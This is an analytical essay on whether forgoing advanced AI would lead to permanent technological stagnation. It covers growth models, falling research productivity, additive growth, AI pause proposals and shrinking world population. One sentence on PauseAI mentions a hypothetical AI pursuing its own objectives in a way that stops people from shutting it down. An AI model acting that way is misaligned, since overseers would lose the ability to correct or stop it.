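# Technological stagnation as the worst case of forgoing advanced AI

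## The argument that giving up advanced AI risks permanent stagnation

Technological stagnation is a state in which technology, and with it output per person, stops improving or improves too slowly to notice in a lifetime. In 2025 some longtermists argued that a future without advanced AI would be one of perpetual stagnation, a loss comparable in scale to human extinction. People debating AI often treat stagnation as a much smaller loss, in which a world that declines to build very powerful AI gives up some benefits but stays safe. Advanced AI here means AI that can do most research and other skilled work without people, which the systems in use in 2026 cannot do.

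Longtermism is the view that decisions should depend mainly on their effects on the far future. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) gives the example of putting more weight on the probability of human extinction than on a present-day improvement like building a hospital. The view rests on the claims that future people matter morally, that there could be astronomically many of them, and that people alive today can influence how the future goes.

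The longtermists who make this argument accept that AI could kill everyone, but they argue that a worldwide pause on AI research is also risky because it makes humanity more likely to stagnate. They would rather advance beneficial AI while building guardrails against harmful AI.

### The four premises

To get from "humanity does not build advanced AI" to "this could be the worst thing that happens", the argument needs four premises:

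1. Without advanced AI, technological progress stops.
2. The stop is permanent.
3. A permanent stop is about as bad as an AI catastrophe.
4. People should choose between building advanced AI and forgoing it by comparing the worst outcome of each.

**Progress stops.** This premise belongs to economics. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, defines technology in The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025) as "doing more with less", and economists mean much the same by it. In the standard growth model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, output per person is

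y = A × k^α

where k is the stock of machines and buildings per person, A is the level of technology, and α is a number of about one third. Suppose A never changes. Doubling k then raises output per person by only about 26 per cent, while twice as much equipment wears out each year and needs replacing. Sooner or later all of a country's saving goes into replacement and output per person levels off. Only a rising A keeps it growing for good.

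So far, A has risen because people did research. Whether it would keep rising without advanced AI depends on how much progress a given number of researchers produces and how many researchers there will be, so data on research productivity and population forecasts both bear on the premise. Advanced AI matters so much to the argument because it could add researchers without depending on births.

Longtermists who make the argument also give more specific reasons. Some scientific projects might take people millennia without AI. Defending the planet against asteroids or managing dangerous biotechnology may require prediction and coordination beyond human ability, and settling other star systems would almost certainly require autonomous machines. These reasons support the claim that some goals are out of reach without AI, but they do not show that progress would stop. A civilization that never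 leaves the solar system could still improve its medicines and crops for centuries, so the premise that progress would stop has to rest on the economics.

**Growth stops permanently.** People living through very slow growth would find it hard to tell from no growth. Output per person doubles in about 35 years at 2 per cent annual growth, but takes about 700 years at 0.1 per cent. At the slower rate, someone who lived to 80 would see a gain of about 8 per cent, which is stagnation for practical purposes.

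A plateau is stagnation at a roughly constant level of technology. A decline is a lasting fall in population, technology, or both, and a collapse is a fast, deep decline. The distinction matters because the evidence for each differs, and because a plateau might not last. Growth could restart after two hundred years, or a society that had stopped advancing could lose the ability to maintain the technology it had. Several considerations bear on whether stagnation would be permanent, including historical cases in which societies lost or recovered techniques, birth rates, the politics of keeping a ban in force over many generations, and the probability that a disaster ends civilization in the meantime.

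**A permanent stop is about as bad as an AI catastrophe.** The philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe in 2020 as either human extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Nick Bostrom, who introduced much of the vocabulary of this field, counts "permanent stagnation" as one form, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, the point at which it has nearly all the technological capabilities that are possible.

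Longtermists argue for the premise with a scenario in which humanity lives on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well off as people are in this century, until a supervolcano or an asteroid wipes it out. Nobody suffers a catastrophe until the end, so the scenario as a whole is catastrophic only in comparison with what might have been. Its proponents put its value at a tiny fraction of the possible total. Whether the premise holds therefore depends partly on how large the future could physically be, but mostly on ethics. People who see no loss in others never coming to exist will value those 100,000 years very differently from people who see it as the greatest possible loss. Those who care mainly about people now alive will consider the health and lifespan of those people instead.

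Maximin is the decision rule that picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If a person who follows maximin is offered either a deposit that will be worth $1,000 next year or a share that will be worth either $5,000 or $200, they take the deposit, however likely the $5,000 is. Defenders of maximin recommend it only under particular conditions, and whether it suits the choice about giving up advanced AI is a question for decision theory.

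The choice of decision rule changes how much the other premises have to establish. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities needs to know how likely progress is to stop for good, and would give a one-in-a-thousand chance of that little weight beside a one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe. Under maximin, permanent stagnation only has to be possible, and the argument then depends on how bad it would be. A reader can therefore accept that stagnation would be terrible but still reject the argument by rejecting maximin.

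### Who gives up what, and for how long

"Not building AI" can mean several policies with very different consequences, partly because people define AI differently. The longtermists who fear stagnation define it fairly broadly, as systems that can plan and that understand their own strategic situation. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI*, Sharpe (2025) would rule out only a much narrower class, artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as a system that matches the smartest humans in essentially all domains, acts on its own for more than a month at a time, runs at least five times as fast as a person and costs less. He would keep programs that predict protein structure and language models that people use as tools, and he doubts that curing cancer or dealing with climate change needs anything more. If he is right, much of the technological progress that the longtermists expect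 to lose would happen anyway.

How long advanced AI is forgone matters at least as much. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Such a pause would delay whatever advanced AI would bring by about six months, which is too short to count as stagnation.

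A ban lasting decades is more serious, because people who would have lived to see the benefits of advanced AI die before it ends. But the world can still develop the technology afterward if it has kept the researchers, chip factories and wealth to do so. Permanent abstention removes that option, and it is the only one of these policies that leads directly to the permanent stagnation the longtermists describe. A shorter ban leads there only if something else happens, such as a decline that begins during the ban.

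The line between a temporary pause and permanent abstention is unclear in practice because some proposals set a condition instead of a date. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a pause until developers can build AI that is provably safe. Its representative explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that this means a mathematical guarantee that a system will not, for example, pursue its own objectives in a way that prevents people from shutting it down. The pause would apply only to the largest models, and every system in use at the time of the interview would have remained legal. It would last ten years if researchers took ten years to find such a proof, but it would be permanent if no such proof exists, even if its supporters intend it to be temporary.

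The argument concerns a decision by humanity as a whole to forgo advanced AI, permanently or for a very long time. If only one country abstains, research continues elsewhere and new products and techniques still cross borders. That country becomes poorer and weaker relative to its rivals, but the world's progress does not stop. Thiel says in The Spectator that he expects the United States to end up "in somewhat better shape" if it embraces AI and Europe rejects it. Sharpe draws a similar lesson from Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled until 1868 and tried to hold technology still. He concludes that a country that holds back alone often just falls behind.

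All countries would only give up advanced AI under a treaty that holds. Sharpe points to the 1975 ban on biological weapons and the 1963 treaty that ended most atmospheric nuclear testing as proof that states can renounce a technology. He concedes that verifying limits on AI would probably be far harder than watching missile silos, and that the money and military power at stake might be far greater than under those treaties. The 1963 treaty also did not stop the arms race; testing moved underground. The weaker these precedents are, the less likely it is that all countries would give up advanced AI for good, and the less likely it is that permanent stagnation would follow. Doubt that a global ban could last therefore weakens the worry about permanent stagnation, though people who oppose restrictions on AI can be tempted to use both arguments.

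### Those who fear non-development and those who want a ban

Speaking at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness in late May 2025, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach said that delaying AI is a bigger existential threat to humanity than building it too fast, according to Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach* (2025). He had explained why two years earlier, in The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*. Humanity, he said, had grown very quickly from a few hundred million people to several billion, like locusts that have started to swarm, and it was not clear how anyone could make this way of living stable. "Per default, we are dead", he said. He mainly meant the end of a technological civilization with peace and plenty of food, rather than outright extinction. AI might change this, he thought, by helping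 people foresee the consequences of their actions and coordinate.

Bach worries about decline, not a lasting plateau. He says that the present arrangement is fragile and will probably not last. His interviewer granted that global warming could do lasting harm but thought it nowhere near enough to justify such fatalism. He asked Bach for the probability that half of all people now alive would die within fifty years from causes other than AI, and Bach said that he could not put any numbers on it. Someone who follows maximin can use Bach's account of how decline could happen, but it offers very little to anyone who wants to weigh the danger of going without AI against the danger of building it.

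Thiel argues that technology has slowed since the 1970s nearly everywhere outside computing, partly because nuclear weapons made people afraid of where science was going and societies responded by regulating it. This stagnation thesis was also prominent in his summer 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. *EA as Antichrist*, a step-by-step reconstruction of his reasoning on the Effective Altruism Forum, connects the thesis to AI. According to this reconstruction, people compete over limited resources when there is no growth, and this ends in conflict. It concludes that societies should accept more risk from new technologies than they do, because AI appears to be the only source of technological growth in the near future.

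Thiel's own remarks to The Spectator are more hedged than that. He said of AI that "we would be out of our minds not to take it" if society has no other source of growth, and his argument depends heavily on that condition. He dislikes several things about AI, including that it may enrich a few large companies and that he expects it to replace labour more than complement it. He also doesn't think it is big enough to close the American budget deficit. This is a case for adopting a moderately useful technology in a slow economy, and it gives only limited support to the claim that progress ends without advanced AI. Thiel also allowed that a society frightened of science, in which nothing much happens, might be harder to blow up, although his instinct is to push back against such a society.

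*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025), an academic response to the Douthat interview, disputes Thiel's claim that the past fifty years were stagnant. It argues that small advances that recombine earlier ones often add up to a transformation, and that Thiel's idea of progress is too narrow and romantic to include them. If those years were not stagnant, they are not evidence that a world without advanced AI would stagnate.

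Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025, take the other side. They want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by international agreement and with no fixed end date. Soares argues in acTVism's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025) that building such a system with current methods puts humanity's existence at risk. Because he objects to the methods, a ban on these grounds could in principle end once better ones existed. Bostrom has replied to them that people alive today will die of age and disease if nobody builds superintelligence. Sharpe would not halt development immediately, but would wait to build AGI until people are far more confident that it is safe.

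## Falling research productivity

The premise that progress stops without advanced AI rests partly on falling research productivity. Economists define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of effective researchers. If a million researchers raise the level of technology by 2 per cent in a year, and a generation later it takes two million to do the same, research productivity has halved even though growth has not slowed.

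The level of technology here means A in Solow's equation. Statisticians estimate it as total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain.

### How much research it takes to keep growing

The best-known measurements are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who found research productivity falling in almost every case they examined. In an earlier working paper (2017), they counted effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average wage of highly skilled workers. This removes the part of budget growth that comes from rising pay and leaves the number of skilled people the budget could hire. Their spending figure for the American economy as a whole is rather broad, since it includes software, books, music and films as well as research and development (R&D).

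By this count, research effort in the United States has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while total factor productivity (TFP) growth has slowed a little. Research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5 per cent a year. Nearly all of this comes from the increase in researchers, with slower growth accounting for less than a factor of two. At this rate, the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

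A national average can mislead, though. If the economy grows by adding product lines, each improved by a small team of fixed size, total research rises with the number of lines. Research productivity then seems to fall even though no team has become less productive. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at individual technologies.

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. This pattern, called Moore's law, amounts to growth of about 35 per cent a year. Sustaining that growth now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by 6.8 per cent a year.

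"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares the growth of corn, soybean, cotton and wheat yields between 1969 and 2009 with the amount of research on each crop, counted both narrowly and broadly. Seven of the eight estimates show research productivity falling, by between 3.3 and 9.9 per cent a year. The exception is the broad count for cotton, which shows it rising by 1.3 per cent a year. In an essay for the OECD, the economist Matt Clancy reviews other evidence that American agricultural progress has slowed, and the slowdown does not seem easy to blame on climate or pests.

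In medicine, research productivity can be measured as years of life saved per scientific publication. In the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one, though it had been rising before the mid-1980s. Measured against all cancer publications rather than only trials, research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006. Publications are also a crude measure of research effort, because scientists can publish more papers without doing more research.

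Among companies listed on American stock markets, research productivity fell by about 9 per cent a year on average, with output measured as growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. It rose at a minority of firms. The main sample excludes decades in which a firm shrank, but the result barely changes when those decades are included with an assumed growth rate of 1 per cent. I would be more cautious about treating these firms as representative, because companies often grow more slowly as they mature, whatever their researchers do.

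Official statistics surely miss some growth, but a steady undercount could not explain the American figures. If research productivity had stayed constant, 23 times as much research would have produced 23 times the growth rate of the 1930s, and nobody thinks the American economy is growing that fast.

The reason research productivity has fallen is less clear. Ideas may get harder to find once people have found the easier ones, but Bloom and colleagues also mention that established firms may do more "defensive" research to protect their market position, and that governments may have cut back on basic research. A government could address either of the last two causes, but it could do much less about a shortage of easy discoveries.

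### Growth with a constant number of researchers

A model that Charles Jones, one of the four economists, proposed in 1995 turns this pattern into a forecast. Its central equation is

dA/dt = αN·A^(1−β)

where A is technology, N is the number of effective researchers and α is a constant (unrelated to the exponent on capital in Solow's equation). Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, αN·A^(−β), so research productivity is α·A^(−β). The number β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers produces the same percentage growth for good. If β is 3, then every doubling of technology cuts research productivity to an eighth of what it was.

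One can estimate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology grows. For the American economy that is about 5 per cent divided by 1.5 per cent, which Bloom and colleagues report as "more than 3". For chips it is 7 per cent divided by 35 per cent, or 0.2. β is lower for chips, even though their research productivity fell faster, because chips also improved much faster, so each doubling made the next one only slightly harder.

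To keep technology growing at a constant rate, the number of researchers has to grow β times as fast. With β = 3, growth of 1 per cent a year requires 3 per cent more researchers every year. That is about 20 times as many after a century and about ten trillion times as many after a thousand years, which is impossible for a human population. Bloom and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. They warn that economic growth could slow if research effort grows more slowly.

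Now suppose the number of researchers stops rising and stays where it is. Write a for A(t)/A(0), the level of technology relative to today's, and g for today's growth rate, which equals αN·A(0)^(−β). The equation becomes

da/dt = g·a^(1−β)

Collecting the a terms on one side gives a^(β−1) da = g dt. Integrating from today, when a = 1 and t = 0, gives (a^β − 1)/β = g·t, and therefore

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + β·g·t)^(1/β)

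The growth rate at time t is g/(1 + β·g·t). The table starts from growth of 1 per cent a year and also shows the milder case of β = 1, in which technology improves by the same absolute amount every year.

| Years from now | Technology, β = 3 | Yearly growth, β = 3 | Technology, β = 1 | Yearly growth, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 1.59 | 0.25% | 2 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 0.03% | 11 | 0.09% |
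| 10,000 | 6.7 | 0.003% | 101 | 0.01% |

With β = 3, technology doubles after about 230 years. The next doubling takes about 1,900 years and the one after that about 15,000, so each takes eight times as long as the one before. Growth keeps slowing but never reaches zero, and technology eventually passes any given level. In this equation, falling research productivity alone therefore does not halt progress. That would require a fall in the number of researchers.

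Output per person rises more than technology does, because a society with better technology can also afford more machines and buildings. If the exponent on capital is one third, output per person grows roughly as the level of technology to the power 1.5. It would be about twice today's level after 100 years, five or six times after 1,000 and 17 times after 10,000.

The last row of the table extrapolates less than a century of American data over ten thousand years, so it is not a forecast. β is also uncertain. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to estimate such numbers, concludes that statistical techniques cannot fully overcome the problems of measuring ideas and choosing a model. One complication is that researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the ideas they produce. When Bloom and colleagues allow for this, research productivity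 falls by 4.1 per cent a year, with a half-life of 17 years instead of 13. That would put β at about 2.7 and technology after 1,000 years at 3.4 times today's level, little different from the estimate without this adjustment.

Better computers, instruments and databases make researchers more effective, but the measured fall in research productivity already includes their effect, so adding them to the forecast would count them twice. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a short post from the progress movement, makes a fair historical case that over the long run such improvements and larger research efforts have more than kept pace with harder problems. Growth has accelerated over most of history, and on this view the slowdown of the past fifty years is the exception. But for a constant number of researchers to do better than the table, their tools would have to improve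 faster than they did in the twentieth century.

### Are ideas or growth harder to find?

All these calculations use growth to measure ideas. If growth per researcher falls, the economists conclude that ideas have become harder to find. But researchers may be finding as many ideas as ever while something else stops those ideas from raising output. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate how many ideas researchers find from how much those ideas raise output. In 2025, Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract of that year's version in a post with the same title.

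They linked American patents to confidential Census Bureau records of private firms from 1977 to 2021. Using patents as their measure of ideas, they then looked for several signs that ideas had become scarcer:

- Patents per dollar of R&D, after inflation, rose among firms in general. They fell among firms listed on the stock market, which is the group that many earlier studies used.
- When a firm spent 10 per cent more on R&D, its patents rose by about 2.6 per cent at the start of the period and by 4.8 per cent at the end. The return is still less than proportional, but it has improved.
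- After accounting for how much research firms did, average patenting showed a clear long-run decline in only 2 of 18 versions of the calculation.
- Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken.

Fort and colleagues also found that two measures reflecting patent quality rose relative to R&D spending: citations from other firms and the number of "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. They think studies of listed or manufacturing firms have missed a shift in where innovation happens. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 per cent in the 1970s to 12 per cent by the 2010s, while firms in information and professional services took over much of the rest.

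In the study's data, influences common to all firms pulled growth down after 2002, independently of each firm's patents. The study does not identify the cause. Possible causes include regulation, market structure, and a decline in how much firms benefit from one another's ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that good ideas "might just be harder to sell".

I think this seriously challenges the explanation that Bloom and colleagues favour, but not their basic observation. Fort and colleagues find the same gap in their own data, where R&D has roughly tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker has stayed fairly flat. On either account, each dollar of research now comes with less growth. Fort and colleagues' test of patent quality also has a weakness, because a patent can raise a firm's sales by taking customers from a competitor, which does little for the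 economy as a whole. They also acknowledge that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and might be getting harder to find.

The disagreement still changes the forecast. In Jones's equation, new ideas per researcher are α·A^(1−β), which rises over time if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1. If patents measured A directly, the rise in patents per dollar would point to a β below 1. With β = 0.5, for example, a constant number of researchers would raise technology 36-fold in 1,000 years, compared with about threefold when β is 3. Growth would still slow down, but much less. And if bad regulation or weak competition explains the missing growth, fixing those problems could restore some of it without more researchers, human or artificial.

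### Adding instead of multiplying

Another objection to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find is that constant percentage growth may be the wrong benchmark. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raised this in an early comment on the working paper. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title for "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

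The economist Thomas Philippon thinks that technology never grew exponentially. Under exponential growth, productivity would rise by a fixed percentage each year, so the gains would keep getting larger. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly the same absolute amount each year. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, he used British data for 1600 to 1914 and American data from 1890 on. The additive model fitted better than the exponential one in every country for which he had data.

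In the 2023 version of the paper, Philippon dates the bends in the straight line to around 1650, 1830 and 1930, when the yearly gain became larger. Between bends, the yearly gain stays constant while the total rises, so the percentage growth rate falls, and it converges to zero if no further bend comes. Living standards still rise by larger and larger amounts, because capital accumulates along with technology.

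*Is Growth Additive?*, by Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), is the most recent case for additive growth. Their analysis started from the assumption that the additive model was probably wrong, but the American data still favoured it over the exponential one. Professional forecasts and productivity figures from other countries also fit the additive model better. Fort and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the rising return on R&D in their data counts against linear growth of ideas, but this evidence is indirect at best because they measured patents rather than productivity.

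If Philippon is right, percentage growth falls because steady invention is divided by an ever larger total, not because inventors have become less inventive. That is somewhat reassuring, but percentage growth still declines. On the additive path (β = 1 in the table), it is down to 0.09 per cent a year after a thousand years.

Philippon's line may also overstate what a constant number of researchers could do. The United States got its steady yearly gains while its research effort grew 23-fold. If those gains required the extra researchers, a fixed number would produce smaller gains each year, and the path would drop below Philippon's line towards the β = 3 column. If the gains came from something else, or the extra research was mostly wasted, the line might hold. Productivity data alone cannot settle this, because they do not show what would have happened with fewer researchers. The bends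 in the line are another reason for caution, since someone who extended the trend of 1800 would have been much too pessimistic about 1900.

### Disruptive papers and patents

People often cite *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) as further evidence that science is running out of big ideas. The study covers about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. It uses the CD index, which is based on what later authors cite. If they cite a paper without the older work it built on, the paper has displaced that work, and its score moves towards +1. If they cite both, the paper has consolidated existing knowledge, and its score moves towards −1.

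The average disruptiveness score, measured five years after publication, fell by more than 90 per cent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by roughly 80 to 90 per cent for patents between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field. However, the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same while other works multiplied.

Holst and colleagues (2024) then argued, in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, that most of the decline comes from faulty records. A paper with no references in the database scores +1 once anyone cites it, because only later citations to its listed references can lower the score. Such records are more common among older papers. When Holst and colleagues checked the original documents, most did contain references that the database had missed. As the records improved, false high scores became rarer and the average fell.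 A plotting error had also kept these papers out of the published charts, though they remained in the analysis.

Funk, Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that they still find a statistically significant and substantial decline after removing the records without references, even in their critics' own regression. The size of the decline is still in dispute, so I would put little weight on it here. Even a large decline would be weak evidence about growth, because a paper that consolidates existing knowledge can do more for crop yields or cancer survival than one that overturns a theory.

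### When slow growth becomes stagnation

With a constant number of researchers and β = 3, growth in output per person would take about 470 years to fall to 0.1 per cent a year, which is slow enough to count as stagnation. By then, technology would be about 2.5 times today's level and people would be nearly four times as rich. On Philippon's straight line, growth would take about 1,400 years to fall that far, and people would be nearly 60 times as rich. Falling research productivity alone could therefore bring a world without advanced AI to stagnation, but only after centuries, when people would be much richer than today.

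Falling research productivity only partly supports the premise that progress stops. It gives a reason to expect growth to slow for as long as the number of researchers cannot keep rising. So far that number has risen much faster than the population, because countries have put a larger share of their people and money into research. That share can still rise, but not forever. Once it stops rising, research effort can grow only as fast as the population does, and if the population shrinks, the same equation gives a much bleaker result.

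## Shrinking populations and the end of growth

Population matters to progress because people come up with ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once. A tractor ploughs one field at a time, so twice as many farmers need twice as many tractors. But the recipe for oral rehydration salts, a cheap treatment for severe diarrhoea, works in any number of clinics at once. Economists call ideas "nonrival" for this reason. Output per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas, not the number per head, and a larger population has more people to come up with them.

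Models in which ideas drive growth usually assume that the population is constant or rising. In *The End of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) worked out what these models imply if the population falls. He describes two long-run outcomes. In the "Expanding Cosmos", population and living standards both rise exponentially. In the "Empty Planet", living standards level off while the population dwindles towards zero.

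Whether technology keeps advancing without limit or eventually stops depends on whether population growth settles above or below zero, and so on whether women have slightly more or slightly fewer than two children on average. That threshold has no special significance for individual families.

### The ceiling on technology

Suppose the number of researchers falls at a constant rate η, so that after t years a fraction e^(−ηt) of them is left. As before, a is technology relative to today's level, g is today's growth rate and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The equation for a constant number of researchers gains one new factor:

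da/dt = g·e^(−ηt)·a^(1−β)

Integrating as before gives

(a^β − 1)/β = (g/η)·(1 − e^(−ηt))

and therefore

A(t)/A(0) = [1 + (β·g/η)·(1 − e^(−ηt))]^(1/β)

As time passes, e^(−ηt) shrinks to nothing and technology approaches a ceiling of

(1 + β·g/η)^(1/β)

times today's level. With β = 3 and both g and η at 1 per cent a year, the ceiling is 1.59. If researchers decline by only 0.5 per cent a year, it is 1.91.

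The ceiling exists because the amount of research still to come is finite. If the workforce shrinks by 1 per cent a year, all its future research will add up to what today's workforce would do in 100 years. A constant number of researchers would also reach 1.59 times today's technology after a century, but they would continue to improve it after that.

| Years from now | Constant number of researchers | Falling 0.5% a year | Falling 1% a year |
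|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.53 |
| 500 | 2.52 | 1.87 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 | 3.14 | 1.91 | 1.59 |
| Ceiling | none | 1.91 | 1.59 |

The three columns stay close together for the first century and diverge later, so a shrinking population would not stop growth suddenly. With a constant number of researchers, growth in output per person takes about 470 years to fall to 0.1 per cent a year. It takes about 220 years if the number of researchers declines by 0.5 per cent a year, and about 150 years if it declines by 1 per cent. When growth has fallen that far, people would be roughly twice as rich as today if the number of researchers declines, compared with nearly four times as rich if it stays constant.

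Jones estimates that long-run income would be 60 to 90 per cent above today's when both rates are 1 per cent. The lower figure corresponds to the 1.59 above. The higher one uses a β of 2 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. He also says technology takes 85 to 133 years to cover half the distance to its ceiling, but those numbers fit a decline of 0.5 per cent a year. At 1 per cent, it takes about 50 to 75 years.

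The dispute over whether ideas are getting harder to find matters much less once the number of researchers is falling. With β = 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, technology rises 36-fold in a thousand years. If the number of researchers instead declines by 1 per cent a year, technology never gets beyond 2.25 times today's level. Even if β is zero, so that ideas get no harder to find, the same decline limits technology to about 2.7 times today's level.

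Jones thinks a shrinking population could not keep getting richer by sharing out the machines and buildings it inherits, because these wear out at 3 to 5 per cent a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 per cent. The amount left for each person would therefore fall.

His simple model leaves out some things that would make matters worse, such as the loss of knowledge. If knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards would fall instead of levelling off.

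The Expanding Cosmos needs ever more people. In Jones's main example, the best long-run rate of population growth is 1.16 per cent a year, which would multiply the population about 100,000-fold in a thousand years and so cannot happen on Earth. A more realistic alternative to the Empty Planet is a stable population, with which economic growth slows but living standards never hit a ceiling. Jones himself stresses that a small population and a shrinking one have very different prospects.

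### Waiting too long

Jones also lets parents in the model choose how many children to have. Parents do not take into account that a child may grow up to have ideas that benefit everyone, so they have fewer children than would be best for their descendants as a whole. Jones sets actual population growth at −0.5 per cent a year, in line with fertility in rich countries, and compares it with the best path.

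At first, a society can still reach the Expanding Cosmos by adopting better policies, such as subsidies for having children. It loses that option if it waits until technology is growing by less than about 0.1 per cent a year, which takes about 240 years in the model if growth starts at 1 per cent. After that, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. Knowledge per person is by then so large that the ideas of additional children add little to it, and even on the best path the population eventually starts to shrink permanently.

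Stagnation is permanent in the model only because people after 240 years would not find it worthwhile to have more children, given what Jones assumes about how much they value consumption and descendants. They could still have more, and growth would resume if the population grew again. The best path is also very demanding, since people on it spend 46 per cent of their time producing and raising children, compared with an eighth in his version of the present.

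### When the world's population will peak

Women worldwide had about 2.2 children on average in 2025, down from 2.6 in 2007, according to the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). The replacement rate is about 2.1 children per woman, and a little higher where more children die young. The population is still growing because the large generations born when fertility was higher are now having children. Demographers call this population momentum, and it can keep a population growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement.

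About 68 per cent of the world's people already live in countries and areas with fertility below 2.1 births per woman, according to UN figures cited in Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people* (2026). Of the 237 countries and areas counted, 131 are below that level.

The UN's most recent full projection, from July 2024, has the world population rising to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then falling to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80 per cent probability that the population will peak before 2100, up from the UN's estimate of around 30 per cent a decade earlier. Wood Mackenzie expected a new revision in July 2026, but that month dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* still reported the 2024 projection of the peak as the current forecast.

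Other forecasters expect the peak sooner. As of 2023, demographers at IIASA, a research institute in Austria, placed it in the 2070s, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington placed it in the 2060s. *Terra Incognita* (2026), by the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, puts the peak at about 9 billion people around 2056, according to Chip.pl's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać* (2026). The two economists think global fertility is probably already below the replacement rate, which they say "has never happened before, not in wars or pandemics" (quoted in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate*, 2026).

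Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick challenge the UN's projections by comparing them with registered births in 37 countries whose records are at least 90 per cent complete. Data from China give their case some independent support. The country recorded 5.6 births per 1,000 people in 2025, where the UN had expected 6.2, and Wood Mackenzie puts its population 9.6 million below the UN's projection. But the birth rate was still above the 4.7 in the UN's low scenario, in which the world's population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7 billion by 2100. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick project a peak close to that one, and Wood Mackenzie did not expect the UN to lower its own forecast that far.

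The UN's population projections have been accurate, at least over a few decades. Its 1990 projection for 2025 was off by less than 4 per cent, and its 1968 projection for 2000 by less than 5 per cent. But most people who will be adults in 30 years have already been born. The UN's record gives much less reason to trust its forecasts for the second half of this century, which depend on how many children people not yet born will have.

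Whether the population peaks in 2056 or 2085 makes fairly little difference to technological progress. How fast it falls after the peak, and for how long, matters more.

### Why fertility might not return to two

The economists Geruso and Spears argue in *With a Whimper*, a chapter drafted in 2023, that there is no reason why fertility should return to about two children per woman once populations start to shrink. Families choose how many children to have, and some choose none while others choose four. An average of two balances births and deaths, but no couple chooses the world's average or has a motive to keep it at two.

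Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick use a hypothetical group of 100 women to show how easily the average number of children per woman changes. If 15 have no children, 10 have one, 60 have two, 10 have three and 5 have four, the average is 1.8. If the childless group grows to 26, the one-child group grows to 23 and nobody has four, the average drops to 1.3, although three quarters of the women have as many children as before.

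Geruso and Spears looked at the average number of children women have had by the end of their childbearing years, in countries with reliable statistics. Among women born since 1950, that average has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries and has not risen above two again in any of them, including several with policies to encourage parenthood. Japan has been below replacement for about 50 years.

None out of 27 countries is strong evidence about the next few decades but weaker evidence about the next few centuries, because the women born since 1950 who have finished having children were all born within about 30 years of each other. The countries are also hardly independent cases, since most grew richer and better educated over the same period.

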